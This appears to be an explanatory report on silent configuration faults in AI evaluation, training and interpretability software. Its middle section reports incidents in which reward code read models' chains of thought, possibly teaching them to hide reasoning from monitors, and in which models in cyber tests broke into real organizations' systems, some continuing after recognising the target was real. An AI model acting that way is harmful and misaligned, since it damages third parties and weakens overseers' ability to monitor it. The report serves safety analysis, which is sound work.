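Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, sorted most of the issues. Two of the researchers first labeled a random sample of 377 issues by hand and settled their disagreements. They then revised the model's instructions until its labels agreed well with theirs. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

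| Label | Between the two researchers | Between the model and their final labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | 91.8% (kappa 0.894) | 94.2% (kappa 0.931) |
| Cause | 78% (kappa 0.758) | 89.3% (kappa 0.873) |

The researchers compared the model with labels they had already discussed, after adjusting its instructions to match them, so its higher figures don't show that it was a better judge than they were. If they used the same issues for the adjustment and the final comparison, the model probably did somewhat worse on the rest. Even at 89.3%, about one cause in ten would differ from the researchers' choice, so small differences between categories in the table mean little.

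### Options that have no effect

Without validation, a program can accept an option and then ignore it. Zhao and colleagues describe a case in COMET, a tool for scoring machine translations. Its `layer_transformation` option selects a function that turns a list of numbers into weights that add up to one. For 2 and 0, softmax produces weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, while sparsemax produces 1 and 0.

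COMET accepted sparsemax as a setting for the option, but two of its model types did not pass the choice to the shared code that applied the function. That code used its default, softmax. Softmax also produces valid weights, so the program continued and printed a plausible score.

This bug has the same effect on the user as a misconfiguration. The saved configuration file would list "sparsemax", so checking the file would not reveal the problem. A researcher comparing the two functions would get identical scores and might conclude that the choice makes no difference.

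A spelling mistake can have the same result. Python programs often look up a setting by name and use a default if they don't find it. If a user types `layer_transfomation`, such a program finds nothing under the correct name and uses the default, softmax. Developers can also write Python functions that accept any extra named setting, including ones the function never uses. Yu and colleagues describe a fix in Colossal-AI that made a function accept undeclared settings so that it would work with an updated library. The change prevents a crash, but it can also prevent the error message that would have exposed a misspelled name.

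Rejecting unknown setting names catches misspellings but would not have caught the COMET bug, because both the name and the value were valid. A tester could instead run the same model with softmax and with sparsemax and check that the scores differ, which doesn't require knowing the right score. The test would have to cover each model type, since only two had the bug.

Nobody has measured how common ignored options are in evaluation harnesses. Zhao and colleagues' "configuration error" category combines settings that don't reach the code that needs them with missing values and bad defaults. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* found 14 bugs (3.4%) in which the software ignored a user's setting. One LangChain user asked for four GPUs, but the program ran entirely on the CPU. That error slows the program down, so the user at least has a chance to notice it.

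### Why scoring errors are probably undercounted

Zhao and colleagues conclude from the 8.3% figure that the main engineering burden in evaluation harnesses is getting them to run and connect to other software, rather than computing the scores. That reasonably describes what users complain about, but it doesn't show that wrong scores are rare, because users notice a failed installation immediately and may never notice a wrong score.

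The scoring errors they describe support this explanation, because users found several of them only by comparing the output with a second number. One harness reported near-perfect scores for a Llama model on a set of summarization tasks, and a user discovered the error by checking published results. In another tool, a metric meant to measure how well two image regions overlap computed something else, which a user found by comparing it with a reference implementation. A new safety evaluation often has no published result or second implementation to check against.

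Scoring errors make up 8.3% of the reports, but their share of all problems could be much larger if users are less likely to report them. The share would be about 15% if users were half as likely to report a scoring error as any other problem, and about 47% if they were a tenth as likely. The real ratio is unknown.

Two features of the study could lower the count further. Zhao and colleagues point out that users who give up during installation never reach the scoring stage, so they can't report errors there. The study also assigns each issue only one cause, so some wrong scores are counted under other causes. For example, Llama-2-7B scored 0.615 on a trivia benchmark with one inference backend and 0.070 with another, which the researchers classified as a mismatch between components.

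However, people who use evaluation harnesses often compare their results with published ones, so they may catch more errors than ordinary software users do. Still, there is direct evidence that silent bugs go unreported in related software. Li and colleagues built a tool to search for wrong outputs in PyTorch's compiler, and it found 23 previously unknown bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them and marked 14 as high priority.

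Most harnesses also lack features that could help users notice a wrong score. Zhao and colleagues found that 96.5% could calculate averages or similar summaries, but only 22.8% could quantify the uncertainty in a score. Without an uncertainty estimate, a user can't easily tell whether a difference of a few points is due to chance. Only 8.8% could alert users when scores fell between runs. Neither feature would catch an error that was present from the start and affected every run equally.

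### How many settings the failures require

No study appears to have measured the interaction degree of failures in this software. Liu and colleagues' study counts 105 "misconfiguration" cases but doesn't separate those involving a single setting from those involving combinations. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) reports that over half of the 31 silent bugs its tool found involved interactions between calls to a library's functions. These aren't necessarily interactions between settings, because a particular sequence of calls might fail whatever the settings are.

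Individual examples show that some failures require a combination of settings. The COMET bug has degree two, since it requires both sparsemax and one of the affected model types. Yu and colleagues describe a crash in Megatron-LM when a user combined grouped-query attention, a memory-saving form of attention, with pipeline parallelism, which splits a model's layers among processors. Moving data between processors could leave it in separate pieces of memory, but the attention code required it to be in one piece. These examples were chosen to illustrate causes, so they can't show what share of failures have degree two.

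To measure how much these bugs depend on configuration, researchers would have to reproduce each one and change its settings one at a time. This looks feasible for the 77 Keras bugs, because Tambon and colleagues kept only bugs that someone had reproduced, often with a short program. It would be much more expensive for large training frameworks. One DeepSpeed bug appeared during the training of a large model on eight high-end graphics processors with about a terabyte of memory, and a user could not reproduce it on a smaller machine.

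## Incidents reported by AI developers and evaluators

Most issue reports begin with a user who noticed something odd. AI companies and government testers can also search their own training records and transcripts, and in 2026 several of them disclosed errors that no user had reported. They describe systems that outsiders can't inspect, and often explain how long an error lasted and how someone found it.

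### Reward code that could read a model's reasoning

Many language models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Researchers read it for signs of cheating or harmful plans that the answer alone might not reveal. This works only if the text reflects what the model is doing, a property called monitorability.

Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, reward code scores the attempt (called an episode), and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The reward code may run a fixed check or get a score from another model, called a grader. Anthropic and OpenAI both try to keep the chain of thought out of the reward code's input.

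Suppose a model is filling in a spreadsheet and one figure is missing. It writes in its reasoning that it will make up a plausible number, then hands in a complete table. A grader that sees only the table gives it full marks, but one that also reads the reasoning gives it a low mark, so training with the second grader makes such attempts rarer. The model can avoid the low mark either by leaving the cell blank or by inventing the number without saying so in its reasoning. If the grader gives complete tables higher marks, inventing the number scores better than leaving the cell blank. The model could then end up inventing just as many numbers, with no sign of it in its reasoning.

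Anthropic disclosed an error of this kind on April 7, 2026. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that reward code had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Customers had been using Opus 4.6 since February.

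Anthropic first called its accidental training on reasoning a "technical error". *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which the company published in August 2026, traced it to several misconfigurations in the software that runs Anthropic's training tasks. These were misconfigurations because Anthropic had intended to hide the reasoning from the reward code. In April, the company had frozen changes to the tasks for about a month to overhaul the software.

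It is unclear whether this was also an interaction. Anthropic had several separate faults of degree one if each misconfiguration exposed the reasoning by itself, or a fault of higher degree if the exposure required two of them together. In either case, the exposure depended on the type of task, so an engineer who inspected only tasks outside the three areas would have found nothing wrong.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier exposures ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). One was a separate error in Opus 4.6 that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. The other, in the older Opus 4, seems to have come from unclear priorities about whether to avoid exposure at all. If nobody had decided on an intended setting, the Opus 4 case was closer to an unexamined choice than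 to a misconfiguration.

Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, argues that someone could have caught the 8% error by inspecting exactly what the reward code received in 100 random samples. If an error affects 8% of episodes, the chance that 100 random episodes include no affected ones is about 0.02% (0.92¹⁰⁰). If it affects 0.01% of episodes, the chance is 99%. Redwood Research also suggests altering the reasoning text and checking whether the score changes, which a program could do for many more samples.

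Anthropic does not know how much the exposure changed Mythos Preview, and its test results are inconclusive. In one test, a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Among runs with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Training that rewarded clean-looking reasoning could have this effect, but so could a general increase in ability. In another test, an investigator tried to extract a secret password from each model over a long conversation. Opus 4.6 kept the secret best. Mythos Preview did about as badly as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic did not list among the affected models, so performance did not correspond to exposure. Isolating the effect would require a comparison model trained in the same way without the error.

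The practical damage was limited because Anthropic did not rely heavily on reasoning text in its safety case. The company has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasoning. It claims only that Mythos Preview can't reliably hide the step-by-step work it does in its reasoning text, and even this claim is harder to trust if some of the training rewarded hiding.

### The dispute over OpenAI's accidental grading

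OpenAI later found the same kind of error in several of its own models when it scanned past training runs with a system it had built to automatically detect training on reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts. At that rate, inspecting 100 random attempts would miss the problem about 22% of the time.

OpenAI concluded that the grading probably did not have a substantial effect on monitorability. It shared a draft with outside researchers, whose assessment appears in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI offered three kinds of evidence:

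- Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores.
- A measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the measure was unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- In experiments that graded reasoning on purpose, the amounts of training OpenAI tried did not change the properties it examined. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models.

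Redwood Research mostly agrees with the conclusion and estimates that the evidence removes 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. Its remaining doubts are about how small an effect OpenAI could have detected.

Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. Redwood Research suggests that such a difference in prompts might change 3% of scores, in which case a 1% effect from reading the reasoning would be too small to notice.

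The other doubt is whether the monitorability measure would detect a change in rare statements. Redwood Research imagines a model that mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and a grader that lowers the score only in those. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning, so the measure would not change. OpenAI staff told Redwood Research that they considered this unlikely but could not share their reasons.

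This scenario involves 1.5% × 0.1% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. The review gives a figure ten times as large, apparently by mistake. Redwood Research then argues that even a tiny fraction of training at this scale could exceed the amounts used in nearly all published experiments on the question. The correct figure weakens that argument for this scenario. The argument still holds for a second scenario in the review, in which reading the reasoning shifts 1% of the affected scores, because 1.5% × 1% does give the larger figure.

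Rare statements are hard to track. If a model mentions such a goal in 0.1% of attempts, a researcher who reads 1,000 random attempts has a 37% chance of finding no mention (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), so finding none after the affected training would be weak evidence that anything had changed. The researcher would need to read about 3,000 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%, and would also need to know the earlier rate.

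OpenAI therefore has good evidence against a large, general loss of monitorability, but little evidence about whether the model stopped making a few rare statements. Redwood Research guesses there is a 3% chance that the training suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or similar warning signs. It thinks reading the reasoning would probably still catch harmful actions about as well as before. Such suppression would do more to hide evidence that the model had bad goals.

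Redwood Research writes that the published evidence would not persuade a reader who assumed OpenAI was reporting selectively.

Developers also train new models on text from older ones, which can pass on misleading habits of reasoning and may threaten monitorability more than accidental grading does. Anthropic acknowledges that early in Mythos Preview's training it used transcripts from earlier models, a chain that goes back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Correcting a setting in one training run may therefore not remove its effects from later models.

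### Cyber tests with an open internet connection

Capture-the-flag challenges measure how well a model can attack computer systems. The model has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened when some of these networks were mistakenly connected to the internet.

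Anthropic's prompt told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the outside company that ran the tests, Irregular, had left the connection open after a misunderstanding between the two companies. In six test runs, models reached real organizations' systems and broke into them. The six runs made up three incidents, each with a different model:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
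- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
- In one run, an internal research model broke into a company's web application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The earliest incidents happened in April 2026, and nobody noticed them for about three months. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then began searching 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. It started the search and suspended its cyber evaluations on July 23, and had identified all three incidents by July 24. Neither of the two affected organizations that Anthropic reached had detected the activity.

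Before July, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterward. With six bad runs among 141,006, a random 1% sample would have had only about a 6% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. To catch the problem, a reviewer would also have had to recognize that the target was real.

The open connection was a misconfiguration. It also looks like an interaction between the prompt and the network setting, because the prompt stated that there was no internet access. Either could have been right if the other had matched it.

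A second incident helps test whether the harm depended on this contradiction. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave models internet access, and the models still took unauthorized actions, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

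| | Anthropic's tests | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Instructions | Said there was no internet access | Did not tell agents to stay off the open internet |
| Developers' misuse filters | Off | Off |
| Runs with unauthorized actions | 6 of 141,006 reviewed | 10 of 122 |
| Models involved | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, a research model | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
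| Time until discovery | About three months | About three days |
| Means of discovery | Search of old transcripts | Alert about unusual network traffic |

The AISI incident shows that models can act against real targets even without a false statement about internet access. A contradiction between the prompt and the network setting is therefore not necessary for this kind of harm, and the incidents don't demonstrate that the two interact. The false belief also doesn't fully explain Anthropic's own runs, because in all four Opus 4.7 runs the model continued after its reasoning eventually identified the target as real.

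A better candidate is the combination of an open connection and disabled filters. Both groups had an open connection and had switched off the filters that normally block attacks. According to Anthropic, the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what its models did. If so, the harm required both settings together. But nobody has reported repeating the runs with the filters on.

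The false statement could still have made harmful actions more or less likely. The rates in the table can't show whether it did, even though AISI's rate is about 2,000 times higher, because Anthropic's total covers many different tests, while AISI ran a single challenge repeatedly. AISI's runs also influenced one another, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Some of AISI's prompts were misconfigured and led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behavior, since some agents with the correct instructions also broke the rules.

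A proper test would give the same model the same task in a simulation and vary the prompt, the apparent connection and the filters separately. Anthropic has begun something similar by rerunning the models with targeted changes to the environment. In July it described the incidents as mainly operational failures, but in August it also blamed two faults in the models: a tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

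### A fault that other changes hid

Users noticed the next failure before Anthropic did. In March and April 2026, some complained that Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | In effect | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Deliberate choice, later reversed |
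| Old reasoning repeatedly deleted from resumed sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Bug |
| Instruction to write shorter responses | April 16 to April 20 | Deliberate choice with an unexpected effect |

The instruction to write less hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the prompt, so the decline may have involved an interaction between them. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks without seeing a decline. When it later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop.

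The bug in the second row appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. Normally, Claude Code sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it with each new request, so the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. Anthropic keeps a processed copy of recent conversations to avoid reprocessing them with each request, but discards the copy after a period of inactivity. Since a resumed session would have to be processed again anyway, Anthropic decided to reduce the processing by deleting the older reasoning once, when the user returned.

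Instead, the program deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn. If a user returned after a two-hour break and sent three requests, the model should have had the reasoning from the first two when it handled the third, but it got only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the model could also lose reasoning from the task in progress. The program kept running, but it repeated itself, seemed forgetful and made strange choices. Anthropic believes that the repeated deletions also made users reach their usage limits sooner, because the saved copy no longer matched the conversation.

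The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. A test that starts a new session and finishes within an hour can't trigger the failure. In a later trial, a newer model found the bug when it could see code from the related projects.

Two unrelated changes made the bug even harder to find. One was an experiment with message queues that ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic's staff missed it even when they tested the version that customers used. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

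This is an example of masking, in which one setting hides a fault that would otherwise appear. Leaving out the internal experiment, whose exact effect Anthropic does not describe, the situation in command-line sessions was roughly this:

| | Display change not suppressing the bug | Display change suppressing the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Session never idle for an hour | Works | Works |
| Session resumed after an hour | Loses reasoning | Works |

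Without the display change, a resumed session alone would have been enough to cause the failure. The mask added a second condition, raising the degree from one to two. A tester whose sessions always had the mask would see no failures, no matter how many runs they made.

Masking also makes test records misleading. A tester who resumed an idle session with the mask in place would see a pass and might cross resumed sessions off the list. In the GPT-2 script, the default position correction masks the batching fault in the same way. To avoid this, a tester has to record every setting in force during a passing run, including those that seem unrelated.

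The three Claude Code changes also made one another harder to identify because they affected different groups of users at different times, so the complaints looked like a vague, general decline. From March 26 to April 7, the lower reasoning effort and the deletion bug were both in effect. Restoring the higher effort on April 7 could not have stopped every complaint, because the bug remained for another three days. A developer who expects a single cause could mistake such a partial improvement for a failed repair.

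### Unintended access in a test of attack skills

AISI also measures attack skills on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. AISI had given Zero Energy stronger defenses than its earlier range and had not deliberately planted a way in.

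A misconfiguration gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, so the test was not quite the one it had designed. AISI disclosed the error along with the results. It also helped the models that their cyber safeguards were off and nobody was actively defending the network. Unlike the extra access, these were deliberate choices about what to measure, so readers can take them into account when interpreting the score.

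The extra access could have raised the models' success rate but is unlikely to have lowered it. The result is still valid if their successful routes did not rely on that access. If they did, the runs show that the models can break in from a better starting position than the intended one. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is sound only if that model had the same extra access.

With 12 successes in 12 independent runs, the true success rate under those conditions is probably above 78% (the rate at which 12 straight successes would occur 5% of the time). More runs would make that estimate more precise but would not correct an error shared by all of them. To find out whether the extra access affected the results, a tester would have to correct the starting access and repeat the test, or examine each successful route for signs that it depended on that access.

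### How much voluntary disclosures reveal

Detailed disclosures can show that a failure is possible and how it happened. Like collections of repaired bugs, they can't show how common such failures are, and a developer has to look for an error before disclosing it. When Redwood Research criticized Anthropic, it praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI later ran a scan and found that it had not fully succeeded, so the earlier lack of a disclosure was poor evidence that no failure had occurred.

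One disclosure can also prompt others. Anthropic searched its transcripts because of OpenAI's announcement, so the number of incidents made public in July and August 2026 partly reflects how hard people were looking. Outside pressure may also lead to disclosure. A letter from the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) describes another incident in which Irregular failed to block internet access, during a test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, and the model broke into an outside organization's systems. The letter dates Meta's disclosure to August 5, but Fortune (2026) credits the news site The Information with the first report, on August 6, and says that Meta then confirmed it. It is therefore unclear whether Meta would have volunteered the information. The incidents involving Irregular show that a misconfiguration at one testing company can affect several developers.

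Incidents that cause harm are also easier to find than the errors behind them. When Anthropic later searched its internal evaluations, it found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used without compromising anything outside the sandbox. A count of break-ins would have missed all of these. During its April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the training environments in use, a rare figure with a known total. But it combines misconfigurations with broken tasks and tasks that let a model earn rewards by cheating.

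The developers and testers also wrote most of these accounts themselves and chose which details to include. Anthropic and AISI both plan to have METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, review their internet incidents. An outside review can check the explanation of a known incident, but it may not find others. Errors are most likely to stay hidden when there is no victim or dissatisfied customer, such as when a wrong setting makes a dangerous model score slightly too low on a safety test.

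## Settings in interpretability libraries and methods

A wrong activation doesn't harm anyone or prompt customer complaints, so researchers usually learn that an interpretability result is in doubt when someone gets a different one from the same model.

### Two ways to expose activations

Most open language models run on code from Hugging Face's `transformers` library, which has no uniform way to read or change the values inside a model. Interpretability libraries add one, either by reimplementing the model or by wrapping the original code.

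TransformerLens originally reimplemented models through its older loader, HookedTransformer, which copies a model's weights into a general-purpose program that gives each intermediate value a fixed name, such as `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`. The fixed names let a script for GPT-2 also run on Llama, but the program may compute something slightly different from the original model. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls any such divergence "a latent source of bugs".

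Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / TransformerLensOrg/TransformerLens issues and pull requests* includes a change that corrected a constant in Llama 3.1's position scheme. An open issue concerns whether TransformerLens had the wrong order for Gemma 2's "global" attention layers, which cover the whole text, and its "local" layers, which cover only recent tokens. If so, short prompts would not reveal the error, because both kinds of layer cover all of a text that fits in the local window.

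NNsight instead runs Hugging Face's own code and intercepts the values. This preserves the original calculation but also Hugging Face's inconsistent names. GPT-2's layers are at `model.transformer.h`, while Llama's are at `model.model.layers`. The *nnterp* library (Dumas, 2025) adds common names on top of NNsight. TransformerLens switched to wrapping Hugging Face's code in April 2026 with a new loader, TransformerBridge.

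A wrapper reproduces any fault in the code it wraps. The Gemma 4 padding fault that atbolsh reported was identical in two releases of `transformers`. A wrapper around either release would reproduce it, while an independent reimplementation might not. TransformerBridge also needs an adapter for each architecture to connect the common names to the original code. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* lists recurring mistakes in adapters, such as leaving out the factor by which Gemma scales its input vectors.

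### Folding normalization into the next weights

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output back to it. Before each reading, GPT-2 applies LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned scale *w*, and adds a learned offset *b*.

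Call the vector *n* after the subtraction and division. If the next layer multiplies by weights *W* and adds a constant *c*, it computes

(*n* ⊙ *w* + *b*)*W* + *c* = *n*(diag(*w*)*W*) + (*bW* + *c*),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and diag(*w*) is a matrix with *w* on its diagonal. The right-hand side needs only *n*. TransformerLens's `fold_ln` option therefore replaces *W* with diag(*w*)*W* and *c* with *bW* + *c*, and removes the scale and offset from the LayerNorm step.

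For example, the vector (3, 1) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so *n* is (1, −1). With *w* = (2, 3) and *b* = (1, 0), LayerNorm outputs (3, −3). If the next layer has weights (1, 2) and no constant, its result is 3 − 6 = −3. Folding changes the weights to (2, 6) and the constant to 1, and the result is still 2 − 6 + 1 = −3. But folding also changes the output of the LayerNorm step from (3, −3) to (1, −1), and TransformerBridge stores this output under names such as `blocks.0.ln1.hook_out`.

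Folding can also break an analysis that repeats part of the model's calculation. The logit lens applies the model's final normalization and output weights to an intermediate activation, to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. The output weights produce logits, the raw scores for each possible next token. The tuned lens first applies a transformation learned for each layer, which is trained to make the resulting predictions as close as possible to the model's own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the tuned lens formula as *W*_U(*W*_ℓ*h*_ℓ + *b*_ℓ), where *h*_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, *W*_ℓ and *b*_ℓ define the learned transformation, and *W*_U holds the output weights.

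That formula omits the final normalization, but the tuned-lens software applies it. In a tutorial on using the lens with TransformerLens, Tuned Lens therefore sets `fold_ln=False`, with a comment that the final layer norm should not be folded into the output weights. If the lens applied the full LayerNorm and the weights already contained its scale and offset, both would count twice. The same numbers show the four possibilities:

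| Normalization in the analysis | Original weights | Folded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Full LayerNorm | −3 (correct) | −11 |
| Mean and standard deviation only | −1 | −3 (correct) |

This is an interaction of degree two, since neither setting is wrong by itself. The older loader folds by default, so the full LayerNorm is the risky choice. TransformerBridge doesn't, so the risk is in older analyses that leave out the scale and offset. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that attributing a model's output to its parts in this way gives wrong answers with unprocessed weights. It recommends `enable_compatibility_mode()`, which restores the old processing.

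Folding leaves the output unchanged only in exact arithmetic, and TransformerLens advises against processing the weights at reduced precision. This advice matters most for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks. According to TransformerLens' *Special Cases*, a small rounding error can change which subnetworks a token goes to, causing a much larger error in the output.

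### Centering the residual stream

LayerNorm subtracts the mean from its input, so the mean of the residual stream doesn't affect what a GPT-2 layer computes. The option `center_writing_weights` adjusts the weights that write to the stream so that each contribution has a mean of zero. The model's predictions therefore stay the same, but the activation *x* becomes *x* − *m***1**, where *m* is the mean of *x* and **1** is a vector of ones.

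This matters for a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each entry of an activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers train probes to detect properties such as deception. If the probe's weights are *p*, its score after centering is

*p* · (*x* − *m***1**) = *p* · *x* − *m*(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + …).

Centering an activation lowers the probe's score by the activation's mean times the sum of the probe's weights. For example, with an activation *x* = (4, 1, 1), probe weights *p* = (1, 0, 1) and a threshold of 3, the original score is 4 + 1 = 5, above the threshold. The activation's mean is 2, so centering gives (2, −1, −1) and a score of 2 − 1 = 1, below the threshold. The score falls by 2 × 2 = 4, which changes the probe's classification although the model's behavior hasn't changed.

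Lowering the threshold would fix this only if every activation had the same mean. A second activation, (1, −2, 1), has a mean of zero, so centering leaves its score at 2. The first activation's score falls from 5 to 1, which reverses their order, and no threshold can restore it. Centering doesn't change the scores if the probe's weights add up to zero. A probe can also work well on centered activations if it was trained on them, because the error comes from training it under one setting and using it under another.

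The older loader applies both folding and centering by default, and the tuned-lens tutorial turns off only folding. If the ready-made lens was trained on uncentered activations, its learned transformation receives a shifted input. The final normalization would fully remove the effect only if the transformation mapped a vector of equal entries to another such vector. The tutorial's plots mostly agree with earlier results, so any effect may be small.

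Centering is valid only if every layer that reads the stream first removes the mean. Llama and many other recent models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. The example vector shows the difference:

| Stream | After LayerNorm | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Original (4, 1, 1) | (1.41, −0.71, −0.71) | (1.63, 0.41, 0.41) |
| Centered (2, −1, −1) | (1.41, −0.71, −0.71) | (1.41, −0.71, −0.71) |

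Centering preserves GPT-2's calculation but would change Llama's. In TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module, users should likewise turn off centering for the weights that read from the stream when the model uses RMSNorm.

The position of the normalization step matters too. OLMo 2 normalizes each layer's output instead of its input. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* turns off folding and centering for this model and logs a warning. It does the same for Shortformer-style models, which keep position information out of the residual stream. A script that requests centering for GPT-2 and OLMo 2 will therefore get centered activations only from GPT-2. A researcher who missed the warning and compared the two models' residual streams would be mixing two coordinate systems.

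Upgrading to TransformerBridge could cause the same mismatch for a saved probe, because the new loader doesn't center. If old names such as `hook_resid_pre` still work, as the TransformerLens migration guide indicates, the old script would run and silently return uncentered values. But the compatibility-mode page indicates that some of these names, including `hook_resid_pre`, work only after the user restores the old processing. In that case, a script that skipped this step would fail visibly.

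### Faults that raised no error

Before version 4.54 of `transformers`, a Llama or Qwen layer returned a tuple, a list-like object whose first entry was the array of activations. In version 4.54, the layer returned the array itself. Dumas reports that this change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, though he doesn't name the experiments.

Such a bug could arise from Python's indexing. A script written for the old version would use `[0]` to get the array out of the tuple. In the new version, affected models return the array itself, so the same `[0]` selects the first prompt in the batch. Suppose a researcher adds a vector to the activations of eight prompts to make the model refuse harmful requests. Only the first prompt would get the vector under the new version. If the vector raises the chance of refusal from 10% to 90%, the researcher would measure an average of (90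 + 7 × 10)/8 = 20% and might conclude that it barely works. The bug appears only with the new version, an affected model and a batch of at least two prompts, so a test with one prompt would pass.

TransformerLens has also had trouble with padding in batches. One user reported that its padding side was inconsistent with Hugging Face's, and a proposed change was meant to stop the library from always defaulting to right padding. Right padding avoids the position fault in the GPT-2 script, but code that reads the last column then gets padding instead of the last word for every prompt shorter than the longest. TransformerLens's current text-generation routine forces left padding for a batch of prompts, even if the user asks for right padding. It also computes an attention mask for single prompts, so that a prompt gives consistent results alone and in a batch.

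A related problem affected circuit-tracer, a library that traces how parts of a model influence one another. It uses a "replacement model", in which simpler networks stand in for some of the original layers. louislichen reported in *Batch vs single prompt outputs differ when using ReplacementModel* that Llama 3.1 gave different results when prompts were run together than when they were run one by one. A proposed TransformerLens fix solved this for left padding, but the problem returned with the replacement model. louislichen suspected that the replacement model changed the padding or mask settings, but the report does not establish the cause. Llama's position encoding depends on the distance between tokens, so a wrong mask is a more likely explanation than shifted position numbers.

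Other reported faults involved the cache, which saves earlier calculations to speed up text generation. Bloom models gave strange outputs when the cache was on. Another fix addressed the cache and the attention mask not working together. Each fault occurred only when at least two particular settings were combined.

### Checks when a model loads

nnterp handles the return-type problem by always giving the researcher the array, whatever the layer returned. It also runs four checks each time it loads a model:

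- The outputs of the model's parts have the expected shapes.
- Attention probabilities, which determine how much each token draws on the others, add up to 1.
- Changing an activation changes the model's output.
- Skipping layers preserves causality.

According to Dumas, these checks caught the `transformers` 4.54 change on the day of its release. They run on the researcher's own computer with the installed versions, so they can detect an incompatibility that didn't exist when the developers tested the library.

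Dumas describes them as sanity checks, and they may miss subtle bugs in attention probabilities or in identifying parts of the model. They are also unlikely to catch the other errors in this section. Centered activations have the same shape as uncentered ones, and changing them still affects the output. The GPT-2 padding fault also produces arrays of the right shape and attention probabilities that sum to 1.

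Comparing numerical outputs with the Hugging Face model's is a more sensitive test. TransformerLens's debugging guide recommends comparing the two implementations layer by layer to find where they first diverge. With 32-bit numbers and a plain attention routine, their outputs typically differ by less than 0.00005, and the guide treats a difference of 0.0001 or more as suspicious. A developer can check whether rounding or a bug is responsible by repeating the comparison with 64-bit numbers. The difference should shrink by about eight orders of magnitude if it comes from rounding, and stay about the same if it comes from a bug.

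The guide also suggests turning off all weight processing. If the outputs then agree, the developer can turn the options on one at a time to find the one responsible. The developer could miss a fault that occurs only when two options are on together if they turn each option off before trying the next.

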